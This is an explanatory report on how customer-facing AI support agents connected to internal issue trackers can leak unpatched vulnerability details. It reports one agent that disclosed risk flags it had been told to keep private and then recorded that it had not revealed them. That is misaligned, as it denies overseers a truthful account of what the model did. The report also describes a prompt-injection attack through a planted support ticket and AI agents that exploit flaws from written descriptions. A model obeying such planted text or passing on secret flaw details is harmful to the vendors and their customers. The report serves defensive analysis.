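# Preventing customer-facing AI agents from exposing software vulnerabilities recorded in internal issue trackers

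## What is in an internal issue tracker, and why do customer-facing agents read it?

Many software companies now use customer-facing agents, which are language models that reply to people outside the company and can search data or use other software before replying. Some of these agents can search the company's issue tracker, the database where engineers record bugs and tasks. Most records concern ordinary faults and planned work, but a few describe vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to break into the software or steal data from it. A vulnerability is unpatched if users cannot yet install a fix, and the company has good reason to keep the details private until they can. An agent could disclose those details to a customer while trying to be helpful or because someone has manipulated it.

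Preventing these leaks is partly the old problem of deciding who may open which record. The newer problem is that a language model rewrites what it reads, so it can reveal a secret to outsiders in words that appear in no company document.

### What a ticket holds

Each record in a tracker is a ticket. In Jira, a tracker from the software company Atlassian, a ticket can stand for a bug, a new feature or a request for leave. Atlassian's *Jira work items overview* describes the fields that make up a ticket. For a bug, the title names the fault in one line, and the description gives the circumstances and usually the actions that make the fault appear again (the "steps to reproduce"). Other fields hold the status, such as "in progress", the engineer responsible and any attached files. Engineers discuss the problem in comments below the fields. They can also link tickets as duplicates or because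 one blocks the other. Each linked ticket appears on the other's page, so information about a flaw can turn up outside the ticket that records it.

An access label is a mark on a ticket that determines who may read it. According to GitLab's *Confidential issues*, an author can tick a box to hide a ticket from the search results of anyone without a sufficient role in the project. Jira's equivalent is a security level, and Atlassian's *What are work item security schemes?* explains that people outside the level cannot open the ticket even if they can see the rest of the project. According to Atlassian's *JIRA Permissions General Overview*, Jira administrators can also let staff restrict individual comments, so two people with access to the same ticket may see different text.

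Labels of this kind let confidential and ordinary tickets share one database. GitLab (2016), whose product includes a tracker, once kept a the public tracker and a separate private one for security reports, found maintaining both a burden, and switched to confidential tickets in a single tracker. This is easier for engineers, but it means that a single permission setting can be all that keeps a program with access to the tracker from reading the security reports.

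A security ticket contains everything an ordinary bug ticket does, plus details that would interest an attacker. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, encourages people who report flaws to include exact steps to reproduce them, an analysis, a proof of concept (code that triggers the flaw) and a suggested patch. Its staff then add the severity and the affected versions. Debate about the severity also ends up in the ticket, because Chromium's *You’ve just been assigned a security bug…* instructs developers to talk to the reporter only in the tracker.

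The draft fix may be stored in the ticket or near it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, lets maintainers draft a security advisory (the vendor's public notice of a vulnerability and its fix) in private and write the fix in a temporary private copy of the code. Only people an administrator has added to the advisory can open that copy.

Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs*, written for Firefox developers, lists the details that give a flaw away: its type, the ways to trigger it, the affected versions and components, any patch in which the repair is obvious, and the mere fact that the bug is security-related. By that standard, a reply can leak such details without containing any code.

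### The life of a security ticket

Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* follows an outside report through twelve steps, and a commercial vendor's process will be broadly similar. When the report arrives, only the reporter and a few people who need the ticket can read it. A member of the security team then triages it by reproducing the flaw, rating its severity, looking for duplicates, working out which versions it affects and assigning a developer. The developer writes the fix, normally with a regression test, which is a small program that tries to trigger the old flaw to confirm that it is gone.

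At this point the fix is in the main line of the code, but most users do not have it. The security team decides whether to copy it into the versions that people already run. When a stable release ships with the fix, the team assigns the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the release notes describe it briefly. The ticket normally stays closed to the public for longer, until 14 weeks after the developer marked it fixed. Mozilla usually waits about six months and a couple of releases, and until then outsiders can see only the ticket's ID number.

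This sequence of private report, fix and publication is coordinated disclosure. A ticket is secret for as long as its details are not meant for the public, and that period has three parts:

- **From report to fix.** Nobody has a repair. The ticket grows from one person's suspicion into a confirmed flaw with a severity rating and a list of affected versions.
- **From fix to release.** The repair exists, but users cannot install it, so the vulnerability is still unpatched. The ticket is now at its fullest, often with a working demonstration and the patch side by side.
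- **From release to opening.** Users can install the fix, though many have not done so yet. The advisory or release notes have made the flaw's existence public, while the demonstration code and the discussion remain private.

Vulnerabilities have become harder to keep secret between the time a fix is written and the time it is released. Anyone can watch Firefox's code, so Mozilla's developers used to disguise security patches as routine changes. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* now acknowledges that AI tools can work out the cause of most flaws, and how to trigger them, from the fix alone, and Mozilla relies mainly on releasing fixes quickly. When a vendor keeps its source code closed, outsiders see neither the patch nor the ticket before the release unless something inside the company reveals them.

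### Why vendors connect agents to the tracker

Support staff consulted engineering tickets before companies used language models to do it. Zendesk's help-desk software lets a support worker link a customer's complaint to a Jira bug and check later whether the engineers have fixed it. AI products automate this work for three purposes.

One reason to read the tracker is to recognise a known bug. Maven AGI sells an agent that compares a customer's problem with existing Jira tickets and, if none matches, opens a new one with the reproduction steps and logs from the conversation. A second reason is to offer a workaround, which lets the customer avoid the fault until it is fixed. AptEdge's product, described in *Bring Jira engineering context into support AI*, cites workarounds and bug status in draft replies so that fewer hard cases go to engineers. The third is to report progress. Intercom's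 customer-service agent, Fin, can use its *Jira integration* to answer questions from live ticket status and release timelines. Maven's agent can write to customers unprompted when a bug moves to "in review" or "resolved".

All of this comes from sellers' product pages, which are good evidence that the connection is an ordinary commercial feature but don't show how many companies have switched it on or what their trackers contain. When a product drafts a reply for a support worker, the worker can remove ticket text before the customer sees it, whereas Fin can answer the customer directly.

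Not every vendor's agent needs the internal tracker. Atlassian's customer support chat draws on published documentation and the bugs in the company's public issue tracker. It can still recognise many known bugs, but this depends on Atlassian keeping a public tracker.

### How the agent reaches the tickets

Software must log in to search a tracker, usually through a service account, which NHI Mgmt Group's *Service Account* defines as an identity created for software to authenticate and perform tasks without a person present. The account has its own permissions, which are often wider than any customer's. According to the group's *Model-connected Service Account*, such an account can look ordinary to the administrators who manage logins, but the exposure grows once a model can use it whenever a conversation seems to require it.

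The agent also needs a tool connection, a defined way for the model to request an action from another program and get the result back. Without tools, a model can only list steps, and the user has to find the document or create the ticket (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Companies can build each connection separately, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers a set of tools, and the AI application, called the client, calls them by name. In an example from the project's announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client calls a tool named "search" with a single argument, the word "otters". The request also identifies the calling application, but whether it identifies the person whose question prompted the search depends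 on the credentials the application attaches.

An MCP server's tools become more consequential when they give a model access to an issue tracker. Workato's *Jira MCP server* lets a model search tickets, open their details and read their comments and activity history. Fin's *Linear integration* lets a company connect its customer-facing agent over MCP to Linear, another issue tracker, and choose which tools the agent may use in customer conversations.

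### One exchange, step by step

The running example is an invented vendor, Larkfield, which sells a server program that converts spreadsheets into web pages. Its issue tracker holds 20,000 tickets, 200 of which describe security flaws that are still secret. An outside researcher reported one of these flaws. If a spreadsheet contains a sheet with an extremely long name, the converter writes past the end of the memory set aside for that name. An accidental case crashes the program, but a carefully built file can make the server run an attacker's code. The ticket contains such a file, the affected versions (6.0 to 6.4) and a draft fix, which Larkfield plans to release in five weeks.

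A customer who doesn't know about this writes to Larkfield's support agent. She says the converter keeps crashing on one workbook, possibly because one of the sheets has a very long name, and asks whether this is a known problem.

Intercom's instructions for connecting Fin to outside systems such as Jira show how the next step works in a real product. Larkfield's fictional agent works the same way.

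1. **The question reaches the model.** The model's input contains the customer's message, Larkfield's standing instructions and a short description of each available tool.
2. **The model selects a tool.** In Fin, as Sher, in *How to set up Data connectors*, explains, the selection depends on the description that the company has written for each connection. Larkfield's reads "search known bugs", which fits.
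3. **The model supplies the search terms.** Fin can take them from the conversation. Here they are "converter crash long sheet name".
4. **The system sends the request.** Intercom's own servers do this, not the customer's browser, and they attach a stored login token. Larkfield uses one fixed token for its service account, and that account can read all 20,000 tickets.
5. **The tracker returns matching tickets.** This step is retrieval: the system finds documents and puts them into the model's input. By default Fin has access to the full response. An administrator can limit it to chosen fields or replace internal wording with language meant for customers. Larkfield has done neither, and of the five tickets that come back, the secret one matches best.
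6. **The model writes the reply.** It now has the customer's question next to a precise explanation of her crash, and the system sends whatever it writes. No employee reads the reply first.

Intercom, which makes Fin, requires customers to prove who they are with a signed login token or a one-time code sent by email before a Jira connection goes live. Larkfield's customer would rightly pass that check, but it does not determine which tickets she may read. Intercom advises companies to check separately, on their own servers, whether a user has a right to the data requested.

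Some systems skip the live search, though the last step is the same. Zendesk's AI agents, for example, can answer from external records that a company has already copied into Zendesk, without searching the tracker when a customer asks a question.

Only one percent of the tickets in Larkfield's tracker are secret, but the search is likely to return one for this customer. It picks the tickets that most resemble the question, and an accidental crash can have the same cause as an attack, so the secret ticket is the best answer in the database. If the search picked five tickets at random, the chance of returning at least one secret ticket would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent.

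Nobody in the example tried to trick the agent, but an attacker could do so through prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because instructions, customer messages and retrieved documents all reach the model as text. Atlassian warns its customers that a model can treat a command hidden in a document as a legitimate request from its user. An attacker can plant the text in a chat message or in a ticket. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through a ticket on Atlassian's support software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. Acting as an anonymous outsider, they submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When a support engineer used an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool followed those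 instructions with the engineer's access rights and wrote internal data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

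## How much does a leaked vulnerability detail help an attacker?

To break into Larkfield's spreadsheet converter, an attacker must decide that the product is worth attacking, find a flaw, learn to trigger it on purpose, turn the crash into control of the server, and finish before customers can install a fix. The details in a secret ticket save the attacker some of this work. The table lists these details from most to least helpful, with the date of the fix last because it saves no technical work.

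| What the reply reveals | In Larkfield's case | What it saves the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration code | The spreadsheet file attached to the ticket | Finding and triggering the flaw, and often much of the work of building an attack |
| The draft fix | The lines of code that the engineers changed | The search, because the changed lines mark the faulty code |
| The trigger | A very long sheet name causes a memory error | The search, and most of the work of reproducing the flaw |
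| The component | The fault is in the code that reads sheet names | Most of the search, which shrinks to a small part of the program |
| That a flaw exists | Versions 6.0 to 6.4 have a security problem | Deciding whether the product is worth the effort |
| The date of the fix | Five weeks from now | Guessing how long an attack will keep working |

This order assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the flaw, but Larkfield's customer already knows that a long sheet name seems to crash the converter, which is more or less the trigger. She doesn't know that the crash is dangerous, and many crashes are useless to an attacker. If the agent replies that the security team is already working on it, the agent has disclosed only that a flaw exists, the second-lowest item in the table, but an attacker in her position would learn that this crash is worth weeks of work.

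Knowing only that a flaw exists is much less useful to someone without such a lead. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group that finds flaws and reports them to vendors, publishes the titles of its open cases. The list kept by its response team, DIVD CSIRT, includes "17 vulnerabilities in Iocharger devices". This shows that disclosure specialists will name a product while they are still handling its case, although the vendor may have already fixed the flaw.

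### Experiments with AI attackers

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a description of a flaw helps an AI attacker. It tested an agent on 15 publicly known flaws, with and without their entries in the public CVE catalogue. The agent used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with a web browser and a command line. It exploited 13 of the flaws when it could read the entries, and only one when it could not.

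The test was small and the model is now obsolete, but the descriptions must have helped the agent exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. Without the descriptions, it still identified the right vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one of them.

CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), divides the information more finely. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects and has four levels of difficulty:

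- At the hardest level, the AI agent receives only the program's source code from before the fix.
- The standard level adds a short written description of the flaw.
- The next level adds a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed.
- The easiest level adds the fix.

The agent succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. For a working attack, the attacker would still have to turn the crash into control of the machine. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the agent succeeded in 3.5 percent of cases from the code alone, about 9 percent when it also had the description, and about 17 percent with all three extras. A mature secret ticket often holds all three.

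Those scores are now far out of date. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. The standard task gives the model a description of the flaw, so the score mainly measures what a model can do once it is told what to look for, although Anthropic presents the increase as progress in finding vulnerabilities. With the source code and a few sentences of plain English, a model can now usually produce a reliable crash.

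A model that succeeds 85 percent of the time with a description can gain at most 15 percentage points from the crash trace and the fix. The description is now closer in value to the demonstration code, so a vendor that removes code from its agent's replies but leaves the explanation gets less protection than it would have in 2024. CyberGym always supplies the source code, so it doesn't measure how much harder the task is for an attacker who has only the compiled program.

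Using a vulnerability description to build an exploit is also cheap. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-Genie, a group of AI agents that starts from a public CVE entry. The agents collect the source code, the fix and any advisory, rebuild the vulnerable program, and try to write an exploit that an automatic check can confirm. They succeeded for 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published in 2024 and 2025 (51 percent), at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. CVE-Genie worked from material that vendors normally publish with or after a fix. Much of it is in a secret ticket weeks earlier, when customers have no fix to install.

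### How quickly attackers act

When a public advisory reveals a flaw, attackers try to exploit it before customers install the fix, and they have become much faster at doing so. Google's security company Mandiant estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023.

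In many cases attackers don't wait for the advisory at all. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported in January 2026 that about 29 percent of the vulnerabilities it first saw exploited in 2025 had come under attack on or before the day their CVE entry appeared. The share for 2024 was about 24 percent. A more recent case involves MiCollab, a communications product from the company Mitel. As Kovacs (2026), in *Mitel MiCollab Zero-Days Exploited in Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks*, reported, the consultancy Accenture believes that hackers exploited flaws in it before Mitel published its advisory, probably with the help of AI. (A "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers use before the vendor has a fix for it.)

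Exploiting vulnerabilities has also become the most common way for attackers to get into an organisation, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches (2026). The study's data end in November 2025, before most of the recent improvement in AI models.

Larkfield plans to release its fix in five weeks, seven times as long as Mandiant's average for 2023. Until then, customers could do little to protect themselves even if they knew about the leak. The ticket would still be useful to attackers after the release. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the rating agency Moody's. During those months, the demonstration file would still save an attacker work against any customer who had not updated.

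### Two breaches of organisations that hold such records

One company has lost records of this kind to a government-backed attacker. F5 sells BIG-IP, a line of products that manage and protect network traffic. Underhill (2025), in *F5 Breach*, counts 48 of the 50 largest American companies among its users. F5 discovered the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October. (INCIBE's *Data breach on the BIG-IP platform of technology company F5*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9 August as the day the attackers got in, but F5's investigators found that they had been inside for a long time.)

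F5 confirmed that the attackers took files from its BIG-IP development environment and from the platform where its engineers keep their working knowledge. The files contained some of BIG-IP's source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was still fixing. Some also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. According to the *Threat Brief* from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, F5 found no evidence that the attackers had reached its support case system. The vulnerability information came from F5's engineering systems, and a vendor gives a support agent access to the same kind of system when it connects the agent to its issue tracker.

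Unit 42 considers the vulnerability records especially useful to the thieves because finding exploitable flaws in stolen source code takes time. Notes on known flaws let an attacker skip that search. F5 disclosed 45 vulnerabilities that quarter, up from six in the quarter before, and Unit 42 infers that the company was hurrying to patch as many as possible before anyone could exploit them.

A capable attacker took vulnerability records from F5 when it had the chance, and F5 probably changed its release plans as a result. There is no public evidence that the records led to a successful attack on a customer. F5 said that it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or allowed remote code execution, and that it had not seen anyone exploit any of the undisclosed flaws.

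The second breach was at DIVD itself. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, reported that the institute noticed suspicious activity on 24 September 2026. The attackers combined two unknown flaws in Zammad, its help-desk software, and took full control of the server within seconds. DIVD attributes this speed to AI agents. The attackers' scripts contained notes in which an agent justified its actions, which DIVD thinks a human attacker wouldn't have bothered to write. The attackers read and copied data before DIVD stopped them from getting deeper into its network.

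DIVD confirmed early on that the attackers had obtained volunteers' data, including DIVD email addresses and possibly contact details. In late November, *DIVD Breach Exposed 15,409 Emails From Its CSIRT Ticket System* (Touil, 2026) put the number of exposed email addresses at 15,409. The attackers may also have taken details of unpatched vulnerabilities. *DIVD Breached via Zammad Zero-Day Chain* (Ferris, 2026) noted on 1 October that DIVD had not said whether anyone had accessed or copied data from its active cases.

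DIVD's vulnerability records would have been valuable to an attacker, because its open cases around the time of the breach included flaws in solar-power systems and car chargers from several manufacturers. But it is not established that the attackers stole these records or meant to. The F5 case is much stronger evidence that attackers want such records.

### A growing stock of unfixed flaws

AI tools now find flaws faster than people can repair them. The best public record of this comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives outside organisations access to its strongest models to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports some findings to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger.

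*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives totals as of 2 November 2026. Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries leaves 5,276. Of those, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to the software's maintainers, had yet to report 193, and had marked only 217 as fixed, or about 0.6 percent of all findings.

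The gap between findings and fixes is widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis on which Poireault's article draws, shows that Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger between 8 September and 2 November.

These figures probably overstate the backlog. VulnCheck has traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic's work, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger may be out of date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger also omits vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. And some of the findings aren't vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports through the project. Of the first 34 he assessed, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity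 flaws.

Even a much smaller backlog would matter to a company whose support agent can search its tracker. A vendor accumulates secret tickets when it receives credible reports faster than it can fix the flaws. If Larkfield's secret tickets rose from 200 to 1,000 out of 20,000, the chance that five randomly picked tickets would include at least one secret ticket would rise from about 5 percent to about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵).

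The French technology site Clubic, citing VulnCheck, reported in November 2026 that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, and that this share has hardly changed while the number of recorded vulnerabilities has doubled. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. If the flaws in Larkfield's 200 secret tickets were typical, attackers would exploit about three of them.

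That is a good reason not to treat every accidental disclosure as a disaster. A customer who hears about a flaw while trying to open her workbook will most likely do nothing with it. But the 1.4 percent is an average over all recorded flaws, including many in obscure products or with trivial effects, and it counts only exploitation that somebody noticed. Most of those flaws also became public once a fix was available. The figure is weak evidence about the risk from an unpatched flaw whose details have reached someone who was looking for them, and Larkfield can't tell in advance which three tickets will matter.

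### Would AI find the flaw anyway?

If AI models can find thousands of flaws without a hint, an attacker could presumably find Larkfield's too, and a leak might save them no more than a few days and some computing costs. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's scans had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October 2026. Other people also seem to be finding the same flaws. In under two months, the ledger's duplicates rose from two to 1,670, more than a fifth of its public entries. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some of the duplicates could also be flaws that Anthropic's own scans reported twice.

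However, an unchecked candidate is less useful to an attacker than a ticket. By October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates, and the company called human checking its bottleneck. Stenberg's experience with curl suggests that many unchecked candidates can be worthless. Larkfield's engineers have already confirmed the flaw in their ticket and established which versions it affects. An attacker needs only one good flaw, so they can be less thorough than a maintainer, but they still have to find that flaw among the candidates.

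The attacker would also have to find it soon. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied how often two parties independently discover the same vulnerability. Within 60 days, someone else found 13.9 percent of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system and 12.6 percent of those in the Chrome browser. Larkfield needs only 35 days. Those rates predate language models and exclude discoveries by criminals, who don't report what they find. But even if AI had tripled the Android rate, about 58 percent of flaws would still go 60 days without a second discoverer. For those flaws, a leak gives an attacker information they would not otherwise have had in time.

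In 2024, Fang and colleagues' agent succeeded 13 times when given a description of the vulnerability and once without it. Today's models need less help to find a flaw, but they can also do far more with a vague sentence from a support agent. How much a leak adds depends on the difference between a model's results with and without the description. The 2026 CyberGym score of over 85 percent covers only results with the description, so it doesn't show that difference.

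The objection is most convincing for popular open-source software, because any attacker can read the code and many people are scanning it with strong models. It is much weaker for a product like Larkfield's converter if the company keeps the source code private and few outsiders have a reason to examine the product. In that case, the ticket may be the only written account of the flaw outside the researcher's notes.

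## How do vulnerability details reach replies when nobody is attacking?

Nothing had malfunctioned when Larkfield's agent retrieved a secret ticket in response to an honest question. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warned in *Position* that companies' AI assistants can leak restricted documents during routine work, such as drafting an email, as well as under attack.

### Search ranks tickets by relevance

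A search scores each ticket on how well it matches the question and returns the highest-scoring tickets. Keyword search looks for words that the ticket and the question share. Semantic search compares meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It could match "the program dies on a tab with a lengthy title" to Larkfield's secret ticket even if the two shared no important words. Many systems combine both methods.

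The table shows the simplest version, a count of how many of the agent's five search terms ("converter crash long sheet name") appear in the title of each of five invented tickets.

| Ticket title | Terms matched | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Converter crash: long sheet name overruns memory | 5 | Yes |
| Converter crash when a chart has no data | 2 | No |
| Sheet name cut off in page heading | 2 | No |
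| Converter ignores hidden sheet setting | 2 | No |
| Long delay when opening large workbooks | 1 | No |

The last column does not affect the ranking, so the order would be the same if the top ticket were public and the other four secret.

An ordinary search returns every document whose relevance to the question exceeds a minimum score, even if the person asking isn't allowed to see it. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls this the relevance-authorization gap. A safe search would also check that the access policy permits that person to see each document. To measure the gap, Arceo and Narsing put 300 documents from three fictional groups (finance, engineering and legal) into one collection and had members of each group ask about another group's material. Without a permission check, the search returned at least one forbidden passage for 98 to 100 percent of these questions.

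The questions deliberately targeted forbidden documents, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary question would retrieve one. It also counts everything the search found, some of which a model may leave out of its reply. But a customer who has run into a secret flaw unintentionally asks much the same kind of question. The more carefully she describes her crash, the higher the secret ticket about that flaw ranks in the search results, and a better search engine will find it more reliably.

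### Four routes into the reply

Once the secret ticket is in the model's input, the agent may quote or summarise the engineers' comments. Suppose a Larkfield engineer has noted that sheet names over 1,000 characters overrun the memory set aside for them. When the customer asks what causes the crash, the agent replies that the converter doesn't check the length of a sheet name before copying it. That sentence appears in no Larkfield document, but it reveals the trigger and the faulty component.

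Government researchers saw similar failures in a joint testing project of the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three unnamed models 12 routine tasks with no attacker present. In one task, the agent had to query a vulnerability database, open tickets about the flaws and write a summary, and the public could read the results. While doing this, it came across exploit details, passwords and internal network addresses. All three models met at least 97 percent of the criteria for doing the job correctly, but only one run in ten met every criterion for protecting the sensitive material. Missing any one of these protection criteria fails a run, so the score doesn't show how often exploit details in particular leaked.

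Another task was to write public help articles from support records and an internal wiki. In the Korean institute's runs, one model did everything the task required but met only 58 percent of the safety criteria.

A workaround can reveal a flaw because it tells the customer what to avoid, which is often the trigger. Larkfield's agent might advise the customer to keep sheet names under 1,000 characters until the next release. That would confirm her suspicion about the name and give her the exact limit. A vaguer workaround, such as turning off the page index that lists the sheet names, would still indicate which component has the flaw.

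The agent has good reason to offer this advice, because a customer with a crashing workbook needs a workaround. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) faults customer-service agents for the opposite failing, withholding information that users need before making a decision. In its example, a shop's agent asks a customer to confirm a cancellation without mentioning a restriction that applies to it. If a company corrects this problem, its agent will volunteer more information.

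A progress update can reveal that a bug is a security flaw without describing it. If Larkfield's agent writes that the security team has approved a fix for release in five weeks, the customer learns that the flaw exists and how long it will remain open. Leaving out the word "security" may not help much. If ordinary bugs wait for the next quarterly release and this one gets its own release, the customer can tell from the schedule that it is a security flaw. Maven AGI's agent can send updates unprompted, so a customer could learn this without asking.

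The hardest leak to notice is a series of answers that are harmless individually. Customers troubleshooting the same crash might ask whether it affects version 5.9, whether long file names also cause it, and whether it happens when the workbook has only one sheet. Each truthful yes or no can rule out up to half of the remaining explanations. If the converter had 64 components, the answers to six well-chosen questions would identify the faulty one, because 2⁶ = 64. Different customers can ask these questions and compare the answers on forums. The agent has only one of these conversations in its input, and that conversation doesn't look like a leak by itself.

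People can also work out a secret from a single fact that an agent treated as safe to mention. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), agents that handled work assignments had read private messages showing that an employee, Alice, wanted to avoid her colleague Bob. Many explained that they couldn't take a task because it would pair the two. That was enough to reveal Alice's preference to someone who hadn't seen the private messages, and most of these explanations went to a channel that Bob reads.

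### Why "do not share internal information" is a weak instruction

If Larkfield added "Do not share internal information" to its agent's standing instructions, an agent that followed the line literally would be useless, because everything in the tracker is internal, including the known bugs, workarounds and release dates that the company connected the agent to provide. To be useful, the model must decide for each fact whether this customer may have it, and the same kind of fact can be safe in one ticket and dangerous in another. For example, a list of affected versions is routine information for a display bug but gives attackers a clue if the bug is a security flaw.

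An agent decides what to share under pressure to be helpful. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 125 simulated office cases where they had to pass on essential facts while withholding sensitive ones, a category that includes vulnerability assessments. Agents that conveyed more of the essential facts also tended to leak more, although the correlation was moderate (0.40). GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, leaked more when the user told it to be thorough. When the user also listed places to look, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and the agent passed on less of what the recipient needed.

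GPT-5 leaked something in about 17 percent of cases where the recipient was outside the company, compared with 42 percent of cases between colleagues of equal rank. The lower rate is somewhat reassuring for a company whose agent writes only to customers, but it is still high for unpatched vulnerabilities.

The best-known test of discretion in customer service is *CRMArena-Pro*, from the software company Salesforce. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two fictional companies' customer databases with about 84,000 records and gave agents 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation. The best agent completed about 58 percent of the tasks when it received all the details in one message, and about 35 percent when it had to ask for missing ones.

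The researchers also asked the agents for other customers' personal data, internal performance figures, and confidential company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. An agent passed if it refused or otherwise indicated that the information was confidential. With the ordinary instructions, none of the nine models did so for more than 3 percent of the queries.

The researchers then added an explicit instruction to decline such requests. The table shows results for five of the models at the company that sells to other businesses, with each query sent as a single message. The task scores cover two kinds of customer-facing task.

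| Model | Secrets protected, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% → 62.9% | 8.5% → 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% → 37.5% | 18.1% → 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% → 34.2% | 12.2% → 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% → 24.2% | 38.8% → 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% → 1.7% | 20.6% → 22.5% |

The instruction helped every model, but even the model that disclosed the least failed on more than a third of the queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the five, lost almost six percentage points in usefulness, while Llama 4 Maverick barely followed the instruction and did slightly better at its tasks. The instruction had less effect in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 62.9 to 47.9 percent.

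These scores don't directly measure leaks, because an agent that looked for a secret and failed to find it would still count as a failure unless it also recognised that the request was improper. The test was also too easy in one respect. Its queries asked outright for things an outsider shouldn't have, so the agent could recognise them as suspicious, whereas Larkfield's customer raises no suspicion because she only wants to open her workbook.

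A more specific instruction can work much better. In *Trilemma*, 71 percent of agents disclosed Alice's preference without a confidentiality instruction, 29 percent with a moderate one, and 1 percent with a strong one. The instructions concerned private messages about colleagues, which described the secret well. But agents still disclosed an employee's lack of experience, which came from the same private conversation, because they thought it appropriate to share. They also deceived people more often. To write an equally precise instruction, Larkfield would have to describe its secret flaws, which would put them into the model's input in every conversation.

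Marking the text itself as confidential is no more dependable. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), 44 of 1,182 test cases contained sensitive items under a banner such as "CONFIDENTIAL", with a sentence forbidding disclosure. Only three of the ten agents leaked less in these cases than in the others, and the other seven did worse on at least one measure. The marked and unmarked cases had different contents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the banner's effect, but it gives no reason to rely on one.

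An agent can also break a rule it understands. In one test by Baek and colleagues, a customer asked for a refund, and the company's records flagged her as a risk. The agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell her about the flags. It wrote her a suitable reply, but in the same message it added notes for the supervisor that listed the flags. It then recorded that it had not revealed them.

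### How much better are the 2026 models?

Several tests from 2026 use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that whether it is right to share a fact depends on who receives it and in what setting. The idea suits issue trackers because they contain information that engineers are allowed to read but customers are not.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update, with private material close at hand. Twelve leaked private material in more than half of the scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 percent and included the required information in 81 percent, so its low leak rate was not simply the result of refusing requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information most often, in 97 percent of scenarios, but leaked in 98 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked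 in 19 percent but declined 42 percent of the requests.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks in software such as email, chat and Atlassian's tools. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leaked in 37 or 45 percent of the tasks, depending on the software that ran it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94 percent. Nearly all the agents completed more than 95 percent of the tasks, so differences in competence can't explain the range of leak rates.

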